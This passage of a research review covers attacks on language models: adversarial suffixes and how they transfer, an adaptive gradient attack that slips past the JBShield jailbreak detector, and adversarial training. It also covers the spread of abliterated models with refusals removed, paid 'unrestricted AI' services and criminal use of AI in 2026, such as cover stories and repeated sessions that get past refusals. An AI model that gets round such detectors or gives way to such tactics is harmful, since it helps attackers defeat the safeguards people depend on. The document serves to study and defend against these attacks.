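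*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model with stronger safety training transferred better to a Qwen model with weaker safety training than the other way round. Attackers would prefer the opposite, so that they could search for suffixes on a weakly protected model and use them against a strongly protected one.

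An attacker who has downloaded the right model may still not have the exact weights a company runs, because companies often fine-tune open models. In *Snare*, suffixes hardly transferred between a base model and the same model with a LoRA add-on. That add-on was a defence designed to mislead suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may offer less protection.

### Testing defences

Developers also use gradient-based prompt search on their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do, which is useful even if few attackers would ever run such a search. A successful prompt proves that a weakness exists, but developers cannot conclude from a failed search that there are none.

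A good example is *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 study of a defence that computes two scores from a model's activations, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported that GCG-based attacks never succeeded against Llama-3-8B. The study changed GCG's objective so that the search would both weaken the refusal direction and lower the toxicity score. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix, but the toxicity score nearly always fell below its own, so JBShield flagged almost none of the prompts.

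Across five configurations, an average of 46.2% of the suffixes drew a harmful answer without being detected, and the best configuration reached 53.4%. These percentages exclude requests for which the search found no suffix. The best configuration found suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100. A search that only weakened the refusal direction reached 6.1%. Gradients were useful here because they could pass through the detector's internal scores, which an outsider who sees only whether a prompt was blocked would not have.

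The researchers then built a new detector that measures the strength of the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much compute.

The study's ban on changing the weights is reasonable for a detector that a company runs on its own servers. If attackers could edit the system, they could delete any detector, so the experiment couldn't help a company choose between them. But the restriction would be misleading if a developer used the result to claim that a downloadable copy of Llama-3-8B was safe. Zingg and colleagues note that language models lack a simple, robust equivalent of a software patch, which makes it more important to find such weaknesses before a system is deployed.

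Developers can also train against the attacks they find. Ideally, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[max over s of L(θ; x, s)],

where x is a harmful request, s is a suffix, L is high when the model complies, and E is the average over requests. The inner maximum requires a new search whenever the weights change. At 1.65 × 10^17 operations per full GCG run on an 8-billion-parameter model, one search for each of 10,000 training examples would take 1.65 × 10^21, or roughly 1,150 processor-hours at the speed assumed earlier. At $2 an hour, that is about $2,300. A developer could afford this for a small model, but the cost rises with the model's size and with every repetition.

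Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks takes less computing than searching for new attacks during training, but it also gives less protection. Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that used some form of fixed-collection training, with success rates of 96% to 100%. They note that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness.

*SecPO* (2026), an adversarial training method against prompt injection, used GCG as an extra check, even though its threat model does not give attackers the weights. Compared with a standard training objective, it reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the success rate of another attack that uses the model's embeddings rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.6%. A developer who tested only with GCG would have missed this increase. *SALSA* tries to widen such tests by sampling many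 different suffixes that are not tied to one request, which can reveal weaknesses that separate searches miss.

Gradients are not always the best way to test a defence. Nasr and colleagues broke or badly weakened all 12 defences they studied, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used gradients on only one, a protective prompt called RPO, and succeeded 96% of the time. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO when they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. They consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text.

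They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition and their automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%, but many people attempted each scenario and the search got only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse. The search was guided by a language model, so these results do not directly measure how people compare with GCG.

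Competitions are expensive to repeat after every change to a model, whereas a developer can rerun a gradient search automatically. Researchers who invent attacks have mostly moved to other methods. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) counted 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks, of which six used gradients and eight used black-box optimisation. Benchmarks and tests of defences still relied mainly on fixed templates, so even a plain gradient search would be a harder test than many of them use now.

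| Situation | Who runs the model | Can the attacker edit it? | Attack the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text from a downloaded model | The attacker | Yes | Editing the weights, or prefilling |
| Agent that reads outside text | Someone else | No | Injections written by people or language models |
| Agent that reads screenshots, built on an open-weight model | Someone else | No | Image patches optimised with gradients, though not yet compared with readable text |
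| Published classifier that screens text | Someone else | No | Unclear: gradient and black-box attacks both work well |
| Closed model from another developer | Its developer | No | Direct black-box or human attacks, not transferred suffixes |
| Test of a defence on a hosted system | The defender | No, by the rules of the test | Several kinds, including gradients adapted to the defence |

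## How many models with refusals removed are in circulation

An attacker who wants harmful text from a private copy doesn't have to edit a model, because others have already published thousands with the refusals removed. In the earlier cost comparison, a ready-made model cost less than prompt search from the first request. The number of such models roughly indicates how easy they are to find, but is a much weaker guide to how capable they are or how often they comply.

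Nearly all the published counts come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Each entry is a repository with its own files, description and download counter, and anyone with an account can create one.

### From one edit to several copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, traced the supply of uncensored models from the original edit to the finished application. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 repositories it found. For January 2024 to early March 2026, this left 12,360 repositories connected with removing refusals.

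| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Merge of an uncensored model with another model | 547 |
| Dataset that GPT-5 classed as malicious | 178 |

At least 1,055 accounts had published models whose refusals they had removed themselves, for example by abliteration or fine-tuning. Of these accounts, 61% had published only one such model, while 22 accounts had produced 31% of all such models.

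Other people then compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on an ordinary laptop, usually with some loss of quality. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also made copies. The copiers work from files that are already public, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinated with the makers of the originals.

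Copying is much more concentrated than editing. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest account alone made 36%. The owners of the largest account describe themselves as a team, run a partly automated process and take requests from the public, which have led to about 3,000 discussions. Another of the three accounts belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models. Only a small part of these are uncensored, so copying many uncensored models doesn't always reflect a particular interest in them.

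The originals averaged 2.4 compressed copies each, but a few popular publishers raise this figure. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 originals, roughly nine each. The remaining 3,279 originals averaged 1.9 each.

### The effect of automation

Until late 2025, removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025, people began using a free tool that reduced abliteration to a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Nearly half of the originals date from those last four and a half months. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

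The tool produced 132 originals in November 2025, about 55% of that month's total, and its share stayed close to that in early 2026. If it made 54% of 338 originals a month, people made about 155 by other means, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 probably came from the tool too, since 38% of all originals in the study had no label identifying a specific tool or method. But the tool may not explain the whole increase. New open-weight models also kept appearing during those months, giving people more to edit.

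People who used the tool were also more likely to publish a second model. About 49% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning, even though the tool's users had only had a few months to make another.

The acceleration reversed an earlier trend. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) analysed Hugging Face data up to September 2025, two months before the tool appeared, and found that growth was slowing, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable models for others to modify.

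In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that removing refusals used to require a senior data scientist but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. That can only be true of small models, given how much computing Anthropic needed to abliterate GLM-5.3. In the data from 10a Labs, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so much of the supply is far weaker than the best available models.

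Models from Chinese developers rose from 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since made up a little under half. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of these models. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, and the habits of individual publishers support this. For example, one of the most productive users of the automated tool took 83% of its models from Western developers.

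### Applications built on the models

Many people use uncensored models through programs that someone else built, without ever handling the model files. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, use one by default or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

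The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the absence of refusals. The last category is broad, and only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. The other 75% of applications could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

An application's existence is also weak evidence that people use it. GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Some had hundreds, so most must have had very few.

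New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, so a surge in new models cannot have started it. 10a Labs attributes the increase to easier installation. Of the applications' instruction pages, 43% mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a user's own computer, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models in Ollama's library powers 30% of the applications. The timing fits this explanation, but general growth in AI software would produce a similar rise, and 10a Labs gives no figures for AI applications as a whole.

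### How often the models comply

A label such as "uncensored" is only the publisher's description. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts about subjects such as fraud, disinformation and political violence. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied at least partly. In a sample of 300 answers, its judgements about compliance matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of cases.

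The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, citing a preprint of the study.) One unmodified model complied with 39% of the prompts, so the other four averaged about 14%. With only five unmodified models, the average is imprecise, and its 95% interval, estimated from how much they differed, is about 4% to 34%. The interval for the modified models is roughly 75% to 85%, so the gap is far too large to be due to sampling.

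The 80% figure is less informative than the gap. Sokhansanj chose the models by family, size and release date, favouring large and recent ones, so they are not a random sample of what is on Hugging Face. The two averages also cover different sets of models, 20 and five, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of any particular edit. One of the modified models was an edited version of the unmodified model that complied with 39% of the prompts, and it complied more often than the original. Some prompts tested rules specific to China or the European Union, which many developers elsewhere have no reason to train their models to follow.

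Still, the modified models failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts, so an attacker may have to try more than one model. That is easy when so many are available, and some comply more often. Hadley (2026), the director of Tech Against Terrorism, tested two uncensored models from public sites in *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of AI and terrorism. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test complied with nearly everything. It was a merge that included another model from the same test, which refused more often.

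Hadley's pilot also found that an ordinary model's refusals depend on how a request is worded. Across all 27 models, most of them unmodified, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. An attacker can often get an answer from an unmodified model by lying about the reason for the request, without searching for an adversarial prompt.

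In Sokhansanj's test, some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion, but their answers would not necessarily be as good.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000, partly because researchers count different things. If someone abliterates a model and three other people each publish a compressed copy, one of them offering six files with different degrees of compression, the result is one edited model, four repositories and nine files. The closest available figure to the number of distinct edits is the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found. These come from a much smaller number of released models, because many people edit the same popular ones.

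The count also depends on the search method. A keyword search finds only models whose publishers mention the change, and it picks up irrelevant ones. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also brings in models for interactive fiction whose makers may never have tried to remove refusals. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the repositories that 10a Labs found through its own search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more than 11,000 models by mapping how models descend from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression. Searching by ancestry can find a modified model even when its name doesn't reveal the change.

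Researchers also have to decide whether to include models that never had refusal training, such as a base model taught to chat using examples that contain no refusals. To its user, such a model is much like one whose refusals were removed. It therefore belongs in a count of the models an attacker can download, but including it would overstate how often people undo a developer's safeguards. 10a Labs counted models whose safety behaviour someone had changed on purpose, though the descriptions it relied on do not always make clear whether a model qualifies.

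| Source | Date of count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match keywords, including copies |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | over 11,000 | Models found through their links to other models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | over 6,000 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated |

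The latest figure is the lowest because it covers only one method, so it does not mean that the supply shrank. WYSU puts the number of abliterated models at about 600 in 2024, which suggests a tenfold increase in two years. But abliteration was new in 2024, so some of that growth must come from people switching to it from fine-tuning.

The total from 10a Labs also depends on how accurately GPT-5 sorted the repositories, which the company did not check against human judgements. If a share p of the repositories labelled as originals really are originals, and the search and classifier together found a share r of all those that exist, the true number is

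3,471 × p / r.

This gives about 3,900 with p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, and about 2,900 with p = 0.8 and r = 0.95, but nobody knows the real values. The study covers only Hugging Face for models and public GitHub repositories for applications, which leaves out private collections, direct downloads and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. It probably also undercounts applications in other languages, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search. The rise after automation is more trustworthy than the totals, since a steady error in the classifier would affect the months before and after in the same way.

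### What a download count measures

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, though 837 of them had no figure available. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The five most popular accounts supplied 60.6% of the uncensored downloads and the top 20 supplied 85.8%, so most of the repositories had little traffic.

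Download counts on Hugging Face don't show how many people downloaded a model. According to the site's *Models Download Stats*, it counts every request for certain files in a repository, including requests that only ask for information about a file without fetching it. For the most common compressed format, every model file counts separately, so someone who copies a repository with six model files adds six downloads. A program that fetches a model every hour onto a fresh rented server adds 720 downloads in a 30-day month.

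The download count can also be too low. Someone who downloads a model once and passes it on, or offers it to thousands of customers through a website, adds a single download. The all-time totals are not always stable either. A user who recorded them daily reported in a Hugging Face forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that some had gone down.

Sokhansanj's breakdown by format probably understates how often people download compressed models, the copies that 10a Labs considers so important. In the breakdown, compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. Yet the largest copying account alone had 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total. Sokhansanj classed a repository as uncompressed if its labels didn't mention compression, so many compressed copies were probably counted in the wrong group.

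Downloading a model can also harm the person who downloads it. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads. Two of them were uncensored models that carried a hidden program for taking control of Windows computers. Hugging Face blocked all five (Dobler, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, 2026).

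### Taking models down

Hugging Face has removed very few of the uncensored models on its site. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. By 11 November, Hugging Face had taken down one model that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, and many others were still online.

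Hugging Face's rules would allow it to do more. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of those rules, lists content designed to disrupt computer systems among the material subject to immediate action. Hugging Face can delete such content and suspend the account responsible, and ConductAtlas notes that users can complain about a decision. Because the rule concerns what content is designed to do, it clearly covers a model advertised for hacking. It is much less clear that it covers a general chatbot whose publisher has removed its refusals, which may be why one model was removed while thousands stayed up.

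Removing an original would have a limited effect because its copies would remain. 10a Labs therefore considers the copying accounts the bottleneck in the supply, where action would affect the most models. One of the three largest, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. Removing all three would eliminate 4,205 copies but leave 3,959 copies and all 3,471 originals. New models might then take longer to reach ordinary users, who rely on the copying accounts to make models small enough to run.

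Even a thorough removal of abliterated models from hosting platforms would mostly just inconvenience attackers, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. People would still have the copies they had already saved, and anyone with the original open-weight model could remove its refusals again. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of the automated tool, told WYSU that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms began deleting abliterated models.

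### Companies that sell access

Most people who could download a modified version of GLM-5.3 lack the data-centre hardware to run it. Companies have begun running modified models themselves and charging for access over the internet, so customers don't need the hardware.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto named after the method, launched a version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, the same month that Z.ai released the original. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". However, its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm and cannot produce images or video, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026).

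In October, Abliteration added a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI". By then, website owners were hurrying to fix two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*).

A company that sells access this way could screen its customers, but Abliteration had not yet introduced robust identity checks in September, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. On its page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company offers customers tools to set rules for their own staff and promises not to keep their data by default. Not keeping data protects customers' privacy, but it would make it difficult for the company to investigate misuse.

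Other companies sell similar access. Venice.ai commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, and 10a Labs found 73 copies of it that volunteers had published on Hugging Face, so a commercial product can add to the free supply. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* resells access to modified versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers through one connection. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large reseller of access to AI models. The two resellers are not directly comparable, but a buyer in late 2026 clearly had more choice, and the models were much stronger.

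These services matter more to the comparison with prompt search than the thousands of small models do. Someone without suitable hardware cannot run GLM-5.3, let alone search for adversarial prompts on it, but can pay for answers from a modified version without knowing how its refusals were removed.

### Legitimate uses and the critics' reply

People who publish or sell these models point to uses that refusals would block. Security testers need working attacks to test their defences, and companies that moderate online content may need examples of abuse to train their filters. Abliteration lists both groups among its intended customers, along with researchers and defence contractors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US government-supported centre for counterterrorism research, told WYSU that police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Abliterated models also refuse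 fewer harmless requests, which benefits ordinary users.

In a more general defence, Weidmann told WYSU that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

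Critics accept many of these uses but object to offering the same models to everyone. 商傳媒 reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, criticised American companies for turning dangerous capabilities into products without oversight. At the time, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Hadley supports publishing model weights but rejects the comparison with a search engine. A model can fill gaps in a person's research, correct mistakes and encourage someone who is hesitating, and these small contributions can add up over a long conversation.

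Hadley says hosting sites and companies that run models for others should share responsibility, for example by checking customers who use modified models on a large scale. He also wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that included such a test. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes close, but it used fine-tuning and did not test abliteration.

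Customer checks would let a security company keep its access while making anonymous use harder. They would not satisfy Weidmann, because someone would still decide who qualifies. They also could not cover models that people run at home. According to SC Media, some security companies find uncensored models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves, so not all of them need a ready-made model.

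## Evidence that criminals use these models

Criminals can download thousands of uncensored models from public sites, but this availability does not show that they use them. Evidence of use comes from advertisements on criminal forums, applications in which researchers have identified the underlying model, and investigations of attacks. The investigations are the best evidence of harm to victims, but investigators seldom record whether the attacker had changed a model's weights.

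### Services on sale in 2023

Most of the early AI services for criminals ran on closed models rather than open-weight ones. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Of these, 25 advertised a total of 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. The researchers bought seven of the services and got two more as free samples.

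They identified the underlying models from source code, hosting pages and network traffic. For three services they also trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models. Its precision and recall in tests were both 0.87, but it would have assigned a service to one of those six even if the service ran on another model. Its results for the three services agreed with the other clues.

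| Service | Underlying model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| BadGPT, XXXGPT, EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | Closed, run by OpenAI |
| Evil-GPT, DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | Closed, run by OpenAI |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | Closed, run by OpenAI |
| FreedomGPT | Uncensored model based on Llama 2 | Open-weight |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | Not identified | Relied on jailbreak prompts |
| WormGPT, FraudGPT and three others | Not identified | Researchers could not obtain them |

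The study classifies the two Davinci models as uncensored because they would produce harmful content without filtering, but they ran on OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI retired them in January 2024, all three services that used them stopped working. A developer cannot shut off an open-weight model this way once a seller has downloaded it.

The researchers also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where people build chatbots by writing instructions for an existing model. Only two used an open-weight uncensored model. The rest used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly all of the 198 relied on jailbreak prompts. In 2023, then, criminals who used AI mostly did so by jailbreaking a model that someone else ran.

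Quality may have been one reason. Code from FreedomGPT compiled in 21% of tests, compared with 67% for EscapeGPT. But the rate was only 5% for XXXGPT, which used the same model as EscapeGPT, so something besides the choice of model also affected the results.

Many of the services were not very useful. When asked to exploit two known software flaws, the nine services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In a survey, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before such models existed.

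Sales figures are also poor evidence of use. WormGPT, the best-known service, took in $28,325 in about two months, but the researchers paid for it and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same problem. Some of that revenue may therefore have come from buyers who received nothing.

### Finding 11,598 models

Members of the same group later studied the open-weight models themselves. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, they gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", to find out which lacked safeguards. Many had incomplete descriptions, and testing every one would have taken too long, so they used the models' family relationships.

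They built a network in which each point is a model or a training dataset. A link between two points means that one came from the other. From the publishers' descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, along with 171 datasets. They then trained a neural network to label the rest. It represents each point v as a list of numbers and updates the list using the points linked to it:

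h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ,

where hᵤ is the list for a linked point u, W is a matrix learned in training, and αᵥᵤ determines how much u counts. To take a simplified example, suppose a compressed copy has a blank description, which gives an "uncensored" signal of 0, and its parent has a signal of 1. If the network gives the parent a weight of 0.8 and the copy's own description 0.2, the copy's new signal is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the network would probably label it uncensored.

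This method labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. On models with known labels, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. The known labels came from descriptions, so this accuracy measures how well the method predicts what publishers claim or would claim, not how the models behave.

The researchers separately tested behaviour by giving 55 harmful prompts to each of 106 models. The 84 uncensored models answered without a stock refusal phrase 69.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the 22 censored ones. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the answers at 4.24 out of 5 for the uncensored models and 1.94 for the censored ones. The abliterated models in the sample answered 68.0% of the prompts, while the models they were made from answered 12.5%. Models labelled "uncensored" evidently do behave differently from censored ones, although they may still refuse fairly often.

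### Models that had no refusals to remove

The study counts any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if nobody removed them. The most downloaded model on its list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models, also base models, are in the top ten. These base models don't refuse requests because nobody trained them to.

These five models had 50.1 million downloads, or 28% of the roughly 179 million implied for the whole collection by its average of 15,461 downloads per model. Adding two chat models published by Mistral brings the share to 40%. Taking "uncensored" to mean "with refusals removed" would therefore greatly overestimate the demand for models with refusals removed.

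The count of 11,598 is also inflated, though it is harder to say by how much. A handful of base models adds almost nothing to the total, but their compressed copies and descendants can also be included. Compressed models of all kinds make up 8,647 of the entries, or 75%. The researchers identified only 548 models, under 5%, as products of abliteration.

### What people built with them

To connect the models with illicit activity, the researchers looked for applications that used them and for discussions of them among criminals.

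| Where they looked | Starting point | Linked to an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 853 applications advertised as uncensored | 52 applications |
| GitHub | 1,045 repositories that mention such a model | 229 applications |
| Three underground forums | 16,106 listings | 32 listings |

For the websites, they narrowed the list to 188 applications that seemed to offer uncensored text, then searched settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the underlying models. They identified the models behind only 65 applications, so the 52 are a minimum.

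Of the 52 applications, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories, with some offering more than one. The study classifies everything except the general chat as cybercrime, which is too broad because sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. The most common violation it documents is commercial use of a model whose licence forbids it, which occurred in 25 of the 52 applications.

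The researchers found that 29 of the 37 role-play applications included characters that users could use in scenarios of child sexual abuse. One of these applications, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users. It banned such material and had begun to remove it, but some users found ways around the rules.

Even for these applications, it is often unclear which model produced the harmful text, because 37 of the 52 also let users choose closed models or open-weight models with ordinary safeguards. The operators chose to offer uncensored models, but users could have picked others.

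Most of the 229 GitHub applications were programs for running a chatbot on the user's own computer for harmless purposes. Only 14 were designed for services the researchers considered malicious: 3 for storytelling and 11 for role-play, including one that imitates Hitler. 10a Labs later classed a quarter of such applications as malicious, using a category that included hacking and fraud.

The forum listings are closer to evidence of criminal intent. Twenty of the 32 listings promoted applications for purposes such as writing malicious code. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to run uncensored models at home as a free alternative to services such as WormGPT. This advice suggests that some criminals were moving from paid services to private copies, where researchers would no longer see them. But the sample is small, and the listings do not show that anyone followed the advice.

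The two studies also disagree about which model EscapeGPT used. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* repeats a report that it ran on GPT-J, but the earlier study saw GPT-3.5 named in the service's network traffic. The traffic is better evidence, because sellers have reason to hide their dependence on a company that could cut them off. The later study also links WormGPT to GPT-J. If that is right, WormGPT's seller had no refusals to remove, because GPT-J is a base model.

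### Attacks in 2026

By late 2026, government agencies were describing AI-assisted attacks in which the tools and victims were known. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) describes ARTEX, a free program that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. Its developer released it in July for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers using ARTEX stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

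ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users connect it to a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the copies that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, their low cost and the lack of noticeable safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing.

This is evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but not that they edit them. By the FBI's account, a cover story was enough to get the model to help. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so many attackers were probably renting access to DeepSeek's models instead of running the weights themselves, in which case they could not have edited them. These attackers may have chosen open-weight models mainly because they are cheap to rent.

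On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), they said that attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs use a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells that access without the right to.

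The statement therefore covers both open-weight models and illicit access to hosted ones. The NCSC did not say how often attackers used each, or whether any of them had edited the open-weight models. It also stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency saw the change in the attacks' speed, scale, persistence and cost. An attacker who wants to find well-known flaws quickly may have little use for the most capable model.

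The security company CrowdStrike follows dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. According to Johnson, CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome, and that many attackers could respond to a refusal by starting a new session and trying again.

Repeating a request works well even when a model usually refuses it. If a model complies in 30% of independent sessions, the chance of at least one success in five is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The attacker needs no gradients, training or access to the weights. This method fails against a model that refuses every time, but the attacker could then reword the request or switch to another model.

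The FBI issued another warning on 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government agencies and police since at least October. It announced no arrests and did not identify the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Court cases might eventually reveal what software the attackers had on their computers.

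None of these official and industry accounts reports that an attacker used a model with edited weights. Commercial applications and forum advice provide better evidence of edited models. The difference may partly reflect the kind of crime. A model is likely to refuse a request for abusive sexual content, but there may be fewer refusals to remove for a break-in because much of the work resembles legitimate security testing.

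### No documented case of a gradient-found prompt

These studies and warnings also don't describe any crime in which someone used a prompt found with gradients. The services of 2023 are unlikely to have used such prompts. The first went on sale in April, three months before GCG appeared. Most of the services whose models the researchers identified ran on closed models, so their sellers could not compute the gradients and would have had to rely on suffixes transferring from another model.

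The lack of a documented case fits the argument that gradient-based search has little realistic use for attackers, but it does not prove that nobody has tried it. None of these investigators was looking for such prompts. A company could notice the nonsense text of a GCG suffix in its own service's records, but only the attacker would see a suffix used on a private copy of a model.

The missing cases are also little evidence of whether attackers prefer editing models to searching for adversarial prompts. In the attacks of 2026, attackers seem to have needed neither, since a cover story or another attempt was enough. That supports the view that prompt search is unnecessary, but for a different reason than how few resources editing takes.

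### Image generators

The evidence that offenders modify open models is much stronger for image generators than for language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open image models on pictures of real victims. Researchers at the University of Oxford later found tens of thousands of downloadable model variants for making fake images of identifiable people, most of them women.

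Two differences help explain why the evidence is better for image models than for language models. First, the images are themselves illegal or abusive, and offenders share them, so analysts can collect them and sometimes recognise the victim, whereas a phishing email or malicious code rarely shows which model wrote it. Second, fine-tuning teaches an image model to depict a particular person, which the original model could not do, while removing a language model's refusals only gives access to abilities it already has. The image cases show that offenders will train open models when they have a reason to, but not that they often need to do so with text.

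### What private use hides

A company that hosts a model can record requests, connect them to an account and share what it learns with investigators. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider has a record of their requests. Published cases therefore overrepresent hosted models.

The size of this bias depends on how much easier hosted misuse is to detect. Suppose criminals commit H offences with hosted models and L with private copies, and investigators trace shares d_H and d_L of them to a model. The ratio of documented cases is then

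(H × d_H) / (L × d_L).

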